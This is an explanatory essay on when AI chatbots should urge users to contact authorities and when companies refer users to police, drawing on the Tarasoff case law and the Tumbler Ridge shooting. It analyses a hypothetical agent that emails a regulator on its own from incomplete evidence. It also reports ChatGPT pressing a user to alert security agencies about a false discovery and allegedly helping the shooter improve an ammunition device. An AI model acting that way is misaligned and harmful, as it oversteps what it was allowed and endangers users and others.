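# When an AI system should urge a user to contact the authorities, and when it must not

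## The three ways an AI system can bring in the authorities

Hundreds of millions of people talk to AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Some of them write about a violent partner, thoughts of suicide, a crime at work or a wish to hurt someone. A friend who heard the same things might tell them to call the police, might call the police without asking, or might keep quiet. AI companies now have to decide which of these a chatbot should do, and courts and governments have begun to ask whether the companies should be free to decide. An authority here is a body with official power to respond: the police, an ambulance service, a child protection agency, a security agency or a regulator.

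Automated filters flagged a Florida man's conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's staff read them, and the company told the FBI. The title of a 2026 article about the case on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人*, means roughly "the first person locked up because an AI called the police", but it was the company that made the report. This distinction matters because an AI system can bring in the authorities by three routes, which differ in almost everything that determines whether a report is fair or dangerous.

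Urging means that the AI recommends, in the conversation, that the user contact an authority. The user decides whether to do so and makes the contact. In a company referral, staff of the AI company pass a user's conversation or identity to police or another agency. In autonomous reporting, the rarest of the three, an AI agent (a model that can operate tools such as email) contacts an authority without anyone having told it to.

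| | Urging | Company referral | Autonomous reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The AI, then the user | Automated filters, then company staff | The AI agent |
| Who acts | The user | Company staff | The AI agent |
| Who sees the evidence | The user knows the facts at first hand; the AI has only what the user typed | Staff see the conversation and the account's history | The agent has whatever files and messages its task opened to it |
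| Who answers for a mistake | The user lives with the result; the company's liability is unsettled | The company, though outsiders can rarely check its decisions | Unsettled: the developer, the business using the agent, or nobody |

Urging has a built-in safeguard because the user makes the final decision and knows the situation first-hand. If a novelist asks about poisons and the AI misreads the plot as a confession, the novelist can ignore the advice. This is probably why companies are comfortable with a low bar for urging. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training Claude, instructs the model always to refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. The safeguard fails, though, when a user trusts the AI's judgement above their own, or is too ill or frightened to weigh the advice.

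Company referral takes the decision away from the user. In the process described in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), classifiers and other automated tools flag an account, and trained staff read the flagged messages and the surrounding conversation. They send a small number of cases for deeper investigation against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the hard ones. If the staff find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, they notify the police. The description doesn't mention reviewers asking the user what they meant.

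*'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such case at Anthropic. On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring picked up the messages, a human team reviewed and reported them, and deputies arrested her at home. Court records list a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said afterwards that she uses AI like a diary. That may be true, and she may also have been dangerous. The reviewers had two messages to judge by and had to consider the safety of the people at the sheriff's office.

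Evidence can also be incomplete by the time it reaches the people who act on it. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Without a chatbot's replies, it is hard to tell whether a user was planning violence, venting or following the chatbot's lead.

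A company can at least name a department that answers for a mistake, but outsiders see little beyond that. In a consultant's commentary, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) complains that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do but not who decides, how fast, or against what threshold. OpenAI has disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals from July to September 2026. As Rijo points out, it has not published how many led to arrests or how many conversations they came from, so outsiders cannot work out how often it was wrong.

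In autonomous reporting, the AI system contacts the authorities itself, without involving even the department. Suppose an agent sorting a clinic's invoices finds what looks like double billing and emails the health regulator. The agent has not seen last month's letter in which the clinic admitted the error and repaid the money, because the letter was in a folder the agent didn't need for its task. No employee at the clinic or the AI company chose to make the report. The Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* objects to comparisons between Claude and a human professional because there is "no license to revoke, no liability to attach". The claim about liability is too strong, since people can sue the company behind a model and some already have. But a lawsuit years later is a weak substitute for requiring a person to sign the report.

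### Which authority, for which user

"Contact the authorities" is closer to a dozen pieces of advice than one, because the right authority depends on the user's role in the events they describe.

If someone is breaking down a user's door, the user needs the emergency number before anything else. If the violence happened last week and the attacker still lives in the house, the user could call the police, but a domestic abuse service that can help them plan a safe exit may be a better first call. A child whose parent is hurting them needs child protection services, or a teacher who can contact them.

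A witness to danger or wrongdoing has more authorities to choose from and usually has more time. Somebody who has collapsed in the street needs an ambulance, while bruises on a neighbour's child are a matter for child protection. Falsified safety records at a factory belong with the factory regulator, whose staff can interpret them. Only reports of espionage or a planned attack, which are rare, belong with a security agency. But a witness may have seen only part of what happened, and the AI then has only their account of that part.

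For a user who is a danger to themselves, the first call is often to a crisis line, a phone or text service for people in distress. Crisis lines are not police services, though some can send police. Anthropic runs a small model over conversations to detect possible suicidal thoughts, and a match brings up a banner with helplines such as 988 in the United States and Canada and Samaritans in Britain. ChatGPT also offers local crisis resources and encourages people to reach a professional or someone they love, and in the most serious cases it directs them to emergency help. OpenAI has a similar rule for teenagers at imminent risk. A person who has already taken an overdose needs an ambulance. OpenAI's published test for notifying police concerns harm to others. For a teenager in acute distress, the company may alert a parent who has linked their account.

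Urging a user to contact the authorities works badly when the user is a danger to others, because it amounts to asking them to turn themselves in. The AI can still press them to call a crisis line or a doctor, or to leave any gun with a relative that night. Referral by the company exists mostly for these users, and it can go to recipients other than the police. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that a group of American prosecutors wrote to the AI companies in December 2026 asking for better safeguards against gun violence, and that they wanted serious threats to go to police or mental health crisis teams.

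A user can have more than one role at once. The man in 凤凰网's story allegedly wrote that he would shoot his former girlfriend and then himself, which made him a danger to both of them. A woman who describes years of beatings and then asks how long her husband would take to die is both in danger and dangerous. The right number to call also depends on the country, and the AI may not know where the user is. After criticism from the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, promised in a letter to a minister that the company would do more to direct users to local helplines "when a user's location is known".

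### What goes into a threshold

A threshold is the level of evidence, severity and imminence at which a report is advised, allowed or required. It has at least five parts, and a case can score high on one and low on another, but people argue about it as if it were a single quantity.

- **Severity** is how bad the harm would be if it came.
- **Likelihood** is how probable it is that the harm will come.
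- **Imminence** is how soon, and so whether anything slower than a call to the police could still work.
- **An identifiable victim** is a person, or at least a place, that somebody could warn or guard.
- **Quality of evidence** is how good the grounds are for believing any of the above.

The last of these is easy to confuse with likelihood. Evidence of a small risk may be excellent if it comes from a careful witness, while the only evidence of a large risk may be an ambiguous sentence in a chat.

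The Florida man's case shows how these factors combine. According to 凤凰网, drawing on the *Palm Beach Post*, he allegedly wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and that he would wait in the car park of her gym with flowers and use a gun if she refused to take him back. The threat was extremely severe, had a deadline, and concerned one particular woman whom the police could protect. The evidence became stronger after the referral, when detectives compared the chat logs with text messages he had sent her directly. OpenAI's reviewers could not have done this from the chats alone. The detectives judged the threat credible and arrested him about six days after the FBI had passed on the records. Because the arrest came first, nobody will ever know how likely he was to carry out the threat. The same problem arises in judging any successful referral, since it prevents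 the harm that would have shown it was needed.

In another case, Brinsa writes, a Claude user claimed in August 2026 to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. He made this specific threat on a Friday afternoon, but Anthropic did not tell the San Francisco police until nine the following Tuesday morning, a long wait if anyone at the company thought the attack was imminent. The man told a local news site that he had been joking. By early September, the police had not arrested him.

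Companies can change one part of their standard for referring users to the authorities without changing the others. OpenAI used to look for "credible and imminent planning". According to O'Leary's letter, its staff may now refer a user who has not discussed the target, means or timing of an attack, if there may still be a risk of imminent violence. Referrals therefore depend less on what the user explicitly wrote and more on how the reviewer interprets it.

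The threshold also ought to vary with the route. Mistakenly suggesting that the user call someone usually just irritates the user briefly, while a mistaken referral can send armed officers to someone's home. The threshold varies with the law too. Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that American law lets a provider disclose a customer's messages if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Lawyers call this permissive disclosure because the law does not require it.

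Any threshold produces two kinds of error. One is silence before real harm, as when OpenAI banned the account of the future Tumbler Ridge shooter in June 2025 without telling the police, about eight months before she killed eight people in British Columbia. The other is false escalation, a report or advice to report where there is no real danger or offence, as when ChatGPT pressed Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no training in cryptography, to warn security agencies about a mathematical discovery that was not real. Lowering the threshold reduces errors of silence but increases false escalations. The size of that increase depends on how rare the danger is among the people whose conversations the system scans.

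### Clinicians, mandated reporters and tip lines

People faced this problem long before there were chatbots, and three groups have left a record of how they handled it.

Lawyers first compare AI systems with clinicians, because therapists in most American states have some version of a duty to protect. This is a legal duty to take reasonable steps, which may include a warning, when a patient seriously threatens someone. Clinicians' experience can show how such a duty affects them and the patients who know about it, but we can learn much less from it about whether a chatbot or a content reviewer could carry out the duty well. A clinician knows the patient, can ask a follow-up question and watch the patient's face during the answer, and holds a licence that a board can take away. Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, adds that an error rate that is tolerable across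 a therapist's dozens of patients may be intolerable across hundreds of millions of people, and that violence is hard to predict even for trained professionals.

Mandated reporters are people, such as teachers and nurses, whom the law requires to report suspected abuse, usually of a child. They are the best source of evidence on what happens when people can be punished for not reporting, including defensive reporting, where people report weak cases to avoid blame. But an AI has only a short written account to judge from, which is much less information than a teacher gets from seeing the child every morning.

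AI companies already have a duty of this kind in one field. American law requires online providers to report child sexual exploitation material that they know of to the CyberTipline, which a non-profit centre runs, and Van Dort puts the maximum fine for the largest providers at $850,000. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with some 200 referrals over violence in a quarter. The difference is weak evidence that companies could report far more threats if the law made them. Possessing an abusive image is itself the offence, and software can match the file against known ones, whereas somebody has to interpret a threat.

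Tip line staff receive reports and do not make them. Their records can show what reports the police would receive, and of what quality, if millions of users followed a chatbot's advice to contact them, but not when a person ought to report, because the records leave out dangers that nobody reported.

### Four positions

Those who favour a duty to warn think a company that learns of a serious threat to someone should have to tell the police or the person at risk. Defenders of confidentiality answer that people will only speak honestly about violence and despair if what they write stays private, except perhaps in emergencies. Others want the AI to urge the user, as firmly as the danger warrants, to contact whoever can help, but leave the decision to the user. The most radical position would let an AI agent that comes across grave wrongdoing report it on its own.

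## The view that AI companies owe a duty to warn

Under American common law, someone who learns that a neighbour is planning a murder generally has no duty to tell anybody. Courts make an exception for people in a special relationship with the dangerous person or with the victim. Advocates of a duty to warn for AI companies are asking judges or legislators to widen that exception.

The case for a duty to warn is strongest where a company's staff have read the conversation. The intended victim has no way of finding out about the threat, while the company knows, perhaps before anyone else, and can act with a phone call. It may already have closed the account, which protects its service but not the person the user wants to hurt. If a needless call means an unpleasant police visit for the user and a needed one saves several lives, silence is hard to defend even when the danger is far from certain.

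### The Tarasoff case

The legal version of this argument began with a killing in Berkeley, California. On 20 August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and Moore told the campus police and wrote to their chief for help. Officers detained Poddar, thought him rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter, told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and ordered that nobody try to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to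 share a flat with him near her home, and he killed her on 27 October, soon after she returned.

That is the account her parents gave in their complaints, and the courts had to decide whether they could sue if it was true. The California Supreme Court's first ruling, *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974), created a duty to warn, which required therapists to give a warning when they determined, or should have determined, that it was essential to avert danger from a patient. The judges added that people who have helped to create a danger must warn of it, and that the bungled attempt to confine Poddar might have put him off therapy and made him more dangerous.

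The court then reheard the case and replaced that ruling. The second *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) required therapists to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A therapist might meet this duty by warning the victim, telling someone likely to pass the warning on, notifying the police, or taking whatever other steps the circumstances reasonably required. The judges based the duty on the relationship between therapist and patient, and compared it with older cases in which doctors had to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease.

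The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The majority replied that therapists need only show the skill usual in their profession, and that an error visible in hindsight does not prove negligence. It added that these therapists had predicted the killing, and that some unnecessary warnings were acceptable given the lives that others might save. The court also limited confidentiality, writing that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". But it said that therapists should not routinely reveal threats, since patients carry out few of them, and that any disclosure should be discreet and no broader than the danger requires.

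Moore did tell the police, but nobody told Tatiana, and the court allowed her parents to sue over the failure to warn her. In the case that established the duty, then, a report to the police, which is what most people now want from AI companies, had failed to protect the victim. The court also held that the officers owed her no warning, because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the therapists had been negligent.

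Two judges who wrote separately raised problems that are, if anything, worse for AI companies. Justice Mosk accepted a duty only where a therapist had actually predicted violence. He wrote that holding therapists liable for failing to predict it would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance", because the profession had no reliable standard for making such predictions. Justice Clark thought the duty would increase violence because dangerous patients would avoid treatment or hold back in it. He also thought therapists afraid of lawsuits would lock up more harmless people, and he cited an estimate of as many as twenty harmless people confined for every one who would commit a violent act. Researchers have since tried to test his forecast about violence using crime statistics.

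### How the standards differ

California's legislature narrowed the duty in 1985. Section 43.92 of the state's Civil Code protects psychotherapists from liability unless the patient has communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims", so a therapist who merely should have seen the danger is protected. The notes to Justia's *CACI No. 503A*, the state's model jury instruction, describe the section's purpose as limiting liability under *Tarasoff*.

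The wording of the duty has changed since then. Under the California Legislature's *AB 733* (2006), a therapist met the duty to "warn and protect" by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. In *SB 1134* (2012), the legislature removed the word "warn", left a duty to protect, and asked courts to keep interpreting the section as before. According to CAMFT's *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence*, guidance from a therapists' association, therapists in California also have a separate obligation. Within 24 hours, they must give the local police the identity of a patient who makes such a threat.

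*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit a warning without requiring it, and four that have neither rule.

Texas is the best-known state to reject a duty to warn. In *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), a psychiatrist's patient had said that he felt like killing his stepfather but had decided not to. The hospital discharged him, and within a month he shot the stepfather dead. The Texas Supreme Court declined to create a duty to warn because the state's confidentiality statute let therapists tell medical staff or the police about an imminent danger but made no provision for telling the victim. A therapist who warned the victim would therefore have broken the statute.

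Washington went further than California in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016). The patient had talked to his psychiatrist over the years about suicide and killing other people, but he never named his former fiancée or her children as targets. He killed her, one of her sons, and then himself. The state's supreme court held that the psychiatrist could owe a duty to anyone the patient foreseeably endangered, even someone he had not named.

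Canada's leading case, *Smith v. Jones* (1999), began when a defence lawyer sent a client to a psychiatrist for assessment. The client described a plan to kidnap, rape and kill sex workers in one area of Vancouver. The psychiatrist wanted to tell the court, although lawyer-client privilege covered what he had heard. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed him to disclose it but did not impose a duty to do so. Its test for disclosure has three parts: whether there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the harm would be death or serious injury, and whether the danger is imminent.

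| Rule | What triggers it | Who must be at risk | What the clinician must or may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California court, 1976 | The therapist finds the patient seriously dangerous, or by professional standards should have | A foreseeable victim | Must take reasonable care to protect |
| California statute | The patient communicates a serious threat | A reasonably identifiable victim | Must protect; reasonable efforts to tell victim and police are enough |
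| Texas | The clinician thinks physical injury is probable and imminent | The patient or anyone else | May tell medical staff or police |
| Washington | By professional standards, the patient is dangerous | Anyone foreseeably at risk, named or not | Must take reasonable care to protect |
| Canada, *Smith v. Jones* | A clear, serious and imminent danger | An identifiable person or group | May disclose |

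A proposal to "apply *Tarasoff* to AI" could mean any of the three mandatory rules in this table, which lead to different results in the case that made the proposal urgent.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. About a dozen employees reviewed her conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. According to The Next Web (2026), which drew on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, some of them saw signs of an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended telling the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account, but she opened another, and the company's system for catching returning offenders missed it.

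The Canadian Press reports in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) that on 10 February 2026 the shooter killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI found her second account only after her name became public, and then gave the police what it had. Canadian ministers called the company to a meeting in Ottawa on 24 February and said afterwards that they were disappointed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

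Two days after the meeting, O'Leary wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. She said that in June 2025 reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral then required, but that OpenAI would now report the same account under its looser criteria. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who come back, and periodic checks on how sensitive the automated filters are.

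O'Leary said the criteria had changed "several months ago", which puts the change before the attack. Global News reported in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* that it asked OpenAI for the date and did not get one. So for some time before the shooting, OpenAI had a standard under which it would have reported the account, but O'Leary did not mention anyone reviewing old bans under it. This is a weakness in a process that starts only when a filter raises a new flag. A duty to warn based on what the company knew would have continued after it closed the account.

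O'Leary's admission does not prove that the June decision was negligent. The company had taken advice and changed its mind since then, and the *Tarasoff* court warned against judging such decisions by hindsight. Even a therapist with the same information might not have had to act. If the June conversations described gun violence but threatened nobody in particular, California's statute would probably have required nothing. Washington's rule might have required something if a competent clinician would have seen the danger. *Smith v. Jones* would have allowed disclosure only if the danger was imminent, which is close to the test OpenAI says it used. This assessment may change once the public can read the conversations.

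David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, told reporters that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", particularly when they face no consequences for failing to meet them. He asked for a single national minimum threshold.

### What the referral count leaves out

The only figure OpenAI has published since then is more than 200 referrals to the authorities from July to September 2026. That is at most about one referral per million users, as the service has hundreds of millions of them. Most emergency contact between OpenAI and the police now seems to start with the company, because governments sent it only 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of the year, according to its transparency page.

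Rijo notes that, besides leaving out arrest figures and the total number of conversations, OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without figures from an earlier quarter, outsiders cannot tell whether the looser criteria changed the number of referrals. OpenAI says the referrals are "disrupting violent plots" and supports this with links to news reports of two cases, including that of the Brazilian farmer whose lawyer denies his guilt.

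The most useful evidence for judging whether a duty to warn is needed would be how many users OpenAI's staff investigated as possibly dangerous but did not report, and what those users went on to do. Tumbler Ridge was such a case, and it came to light only because people died. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027 and covering July to December 2026. The company has not committed to including referral counts by country or any figure for cases it declined to refer.

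### What the law requires now

North American law mostly permits companies to report threats of violence without requiring them to. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act, a federal law on the privacy of electronic messages, generally forbids providers to give customers' communications to the government, with an exception for life-threatening emergencies in section 2702 of the federal criminal code. Canada's private-sector privacy law, PIPEDA, has a similar exception, but unusually requires the organisation to promptly tell the person in writing that it has disclosed their information. Van Dort points out that neither law required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account.

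Even American law on this is less certain than it looks. OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act when it asked a California court to keep the shooter's chats sealed, and on 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She was ruling on secrecy in one set of lawsuits and did not settle the question. But if other courts decide that the Act does not cover chatbots, neither its ban on disclosure nor its emergency exception will apply, and companies will be freer to report users than most people have assumed.

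Europe comes closest to a general duty. Under Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a hosting provider that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or the courts, whether the crime has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The article covers hosting services of every size, although Van Dort describes it as a duty on large online platforms. A suspicion is enough to trigger the duty, and the danger need not be imminent. It is unclear whether a chatbot company provides "hosting", which the Act defines as storing information that a user supplies, at the user's request. A saved chat history fits that definition fairly well, and better than a live exchange does. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, so it presumably accepts that at least part of its business is covered.

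Van Dort wants American legislators to go further and copy the law on child abuse images. Companies would have to send serious threats to a central tip line, where experts would decide which ones the police should see. This would take the decision away from companies, which have their own reputations to protect, and give every provider the same threshold. It would also make over-reporting easy, because a company could send in every doubtful case and leave the experts to judge it.

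### The lawsuits

The families are asking the courts to find that a duty already exists. The parents of a girl the shooter critically wounded sued in March 2026, alleging that OpenAI knew an attack was coming (The Associated Press, 2026). Seven suits followed in federal court in California on 29 April, and *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reported thirty more on 2 September from people present at the shooting. Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026).

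On 21 September the Province of British Columbia and the local school board also sued. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), a consultant's reading of the court papers, counts theirs as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court. They want to recover public money, including the cost of policing, health care, and demolishing and replacing the school. British Columbia passed special statutes for its suits against the tobacco and opioid industries, but this time it relies on California common law, starting with *Tarasoff*.

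The central claim is that OpenAI's reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but that its leaders refused. The other claims include aiding and abetting the attack, and negligent entrustment, meaning that OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had already banned for violent misuse. Another is negligent undertaking, which may matter more than its place in the list suggests. Under this theory, OpenAI told the public that it detects and refers threats, then did so carelessly. The Province would not have to show that a chatbot company resembles a therapist, but it would probably have to show that somebody relied on OpenAI's statements.

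These are all allegations, and OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company filed dozens of motions. OpenAI argues that the cases belong in Canada because the victims, the police, the mental health providers and the school officials are all in British Columbia, along with much of the evidence about what caused the attack (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). Moving the cases would also make it easier to argue that Canadian law governs, and Canada has no settled equivalent of the *Tarasoff* duty.

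As of 5 December 2026, there was no reported ruling on the motions or on the duty itself. Judge Corley's decision of 3 December dealt only with the chat logs. She ordered that they be released on 8 December, except for passages about making weapons and explosives.

### How far a company resembles a therapist

Lior argues for a narrow duty on AI companies and thinks it might fit them more easily than it fits therapists. A therapist who warns a victim breaks a professional promise of secrecy, whereas a chatbot company has made a much weaker promise. The duty would also turn a dispute about defective software into an ordinary negligence question of whether the company did what a careful company would have done once it had the warning signs. Ryan Calo, a law professor, offers a more conditional version in the Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), wondering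 whether the therapist's duty might be appropriate where a person is using the chatbot in place of a therapist.

The comparison is strong on knowledge in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where people read the messages and discussed them, and some allegedly reached the same conclusion as Moore. In both accounts, a superior overruled the person who raised the alarm. The California court let the Tarasoffs' claim for failure to warn proceed against both Moore and Powelson, so an internal disagreement would not necessarily excuse a company. The comparison is much weaker where only a filter has flagged a conversation, because no person has read it or reached any conclusion about the user.

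The relationship between therapist and patient is harder to match. Moore was treating Poddar, while a content reviewer reads part of a stranger's chat history once and cannot ask questions. The reviewer's position is closer to that of the campus police, who met Poddar, formed an opinion of him and owed Tatiana no duty. The families' best reply is that the user's relationship is with the company, not the reviewer. ChatGPT may have talked with a user every night for months, and a user who treats it as a confidant may tell it more than any clinician would hear. I think Calo's condition is the right one to argue for here, but it would not cover a user who asks about weapons and never confides anything.

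Reviewers also lack the kind of profession the court relied on. Therapists can testify about what another therapist should have predicted under accepted practice, but nobody licenses people to assess danger from chat logs, and every company writes its own criteria. Mosk's objection that there was no standard to apply is therefore stronger for AI companies than it was for psychiatrists in 1976. Lior raises the same difficulty and adds that many threats in chats have no identifiable victim, which leaves it unclear whom the company would have to protect.

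A company may be more responsible than a therapist in one respect, because its chatbot's replies can encourage a user, whereas Moore did nothing to encourage Poddar. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the Tumbler Ridge shooter had made and later advised her on improving it. If the logs confirm this, the claim against OpenAI rests on more than a failure to warn, and it begins to resemble the California court's 1974 reasoning, replaced two years later, that people who help create a danger must warn of it. OpenAI's ban, like the failed attempt to confine Poddar, may also have ended the only contact through which anyone was watching, since she continued from an account that OpenAI had not connected to her.

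Lior would consider extending the duty to users who are a danger to themselves. Her example is *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. Warning the victim makes no sense when the victim is the user, so Lior suggests that users name an emergency contact. OpenAI has also taken a small step in this direction for violence. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that, since July 2026, parents with linked accounts get an alert if the company deactivates a teenager's account over violence. The *Tarasoff* court would have recognised this alert as a possible protective step, and it does not involve the police.

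The difference in scale matters most for how a duty should be written. Unlike a therapist, who cannot avoid hearing what patients say, a company can choose not to look at its users' conversations. If liability depends on what its reviewers know, the easiest defence is to review less. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness, though the child abuse reporting law that Van Dort takes as her model does not require companies to search for anything. Mosk's version, a duty that begins only when staff have actually concluded that a user is seriously dangerous, is the easiest to defend on the evidence, but it is also the one companies could most easily evade. A legislature could prevent this evasion by requiring large providers to look for threats and have people review them. That would mean ordering companies to read users' private conversations on the state's behalf, which in the United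 States may conflict with the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches.

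## The view that conversations should stay confidential

People who defend confidentiality argue that the harm begins when a company starts reading what its users write, before anyone calls the police. Dangerous users are rare and hard to identify in advance, so a company that wants to find them has to scan everyone's conversations, including those of a crime novelist or a man whose wife has just left him and who is writing things he will be ashamed of the next day.

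Bill C-34 would make chatbot companies in Canada interrupt conversations about suicide or serious violence. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil-liberties group, argues in the *Epoch Times* that no system can reliably find those conversations without scrutinising a vast number of lawful ones. He expects people who know about the scrutiny to avoid asking about terrorism, crime, extremist politics or mental health, even when they have good reason to ask.

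Confidentiality may also protect the people a report is meant to protect. Suppose a man is frightened by his thoughts of hurting his former wife and tells a chatbot because he can't face telling a person. The chatbot might calm him down or persuade him to leave his gun with his brother. If he expects a report, he may write nothing and get no help. Justice Clark predicted the same of dangerous patients in his *Tarasoff* opinion, and some abuse survivors have told researchers that reporting laws kept them from asking for help.

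### Private conversations without a warrant

When American police ask for a user's chats, OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) requires a search warrant or its equivalent, which normally means that a judge has found probable cause. OpenAI also promises to tell the user before handing anything over, unless the law forbids it or there is an exceptional reason to wait, such as an emergency. But when a company makes a referral itself, the police can receive the same messages without a judge seeing them first. Neilson worries that referrals will become a routine way around the warrant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, has pressed AI companies to fight bulk demands for chat logs and to warn users before complying with a demand, but these protections do little when the company starts the disclosure.

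Police have long been allowed to enter a house without a warrant in an emergency, such as when they hear screaming, and few civil libertarians object. But the officers may later have to justify the entry to a judge. When a company decides that a chat is an emergency, a court will probably examine that decision only if prosecutors bring charges. Users whom the police investigate but don't pursue may never learn that they were reported.

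Futurism raised a further problem when OpenAI described its referrals. A "swatter", someone who tricks armed police into raiding another person's home, could pose as the victim and type threats that would look like a confession in the chat log.

### When a company searches for the state

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrain private companies. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that their search did not violate the amendment, because they were private people acting on their own. By the same reasoning, an AI company does not violate the amendment if it chooses to scan its own service and tells the FBI what its staff have read.

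If a company scans conversations because the law requires it to, courts may treat the scans as government searches. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned private railways that tested their crews' blood and urine under federal safety rules. The Supreme Court treated the tests as government searches, including those the rules permitted but did not require, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the results.

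In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to online reports. AOL's filter had matched one picture attached to Walter Ackerman's email with a known image of child abuse. AOL forwarded the email and its four attachments to the non-profit centre that runs the CyberTipline, where an analyst opened them all. The court held that the centre was a government body, or at least the government's agent, because Congress had given it special law-enforcement duties and powers. Opening the email was therefore a search, and a wider one than AOL's, since the filter had identified only one picture. The courts later let prosecutors use the evidence anyway, because the analyst had relied in good faith on the law as it then stood.

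This complicates Van Dort's proposal for a central tip line for threats. Experts at the centre would need context to tell a threat from a short story, but if the centre counts as part of the government, they might need a warrant to read any message that the company's staff had not already read. A law requiring companies to scan messages would create a bigger problem, because the scanning itself might count as a government search of every user. American child abuse law avoids this by not requiring companies to search.

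The doctrine would not necessarily defeat a scanning law. The court in *Skinner* upheld the railway tests because preventing train crashes was a special need separate from ordinary policing, and a government could say the same about preventing massacres. But the Supreme Court rejected the special-need argument in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), where a public hospital had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and given positive results to the police. It did so because police involvement was central to how the programme worked. A duty to scan chats and report users looks more like the hospital's programme than the railway tests. Even if a court found the scanning unconstitutional, the usual remedy is to exclude the evidence from trial, so compulsory scanning could stop an attack but leave prosecutors unable to secure a conviction.

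### Penalties for staying silent

Neilson's other main argument is about incentives. The Canadian bill sets fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue and leaves important duties vague, so he expects companies to send police doubtful cases "out of an abundance of caution". Companies would bear the consequences of not reporting, while users would bear those of a needless report. By Neilson's own account, though, the bill would require companies to disclose to a regulator any criteria they use for reporting people to the police, but would not require them to report anyone. His forecast therefore depends on how cautiously companies' lawyers would interpret the bill.

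American companies already face similar pressure from lawsuits. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, expressed some sympathy for the company when the *San Francisco Standard*, a local news site, asked him about one of Anthropic's calls to the police. He said a company that stays silent faces "significant liability" if a crime follows. But he added, in remarks repeated in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, that the more people hate AI companies, the more pressure the companies will feel to report users who shouldn't be targets.

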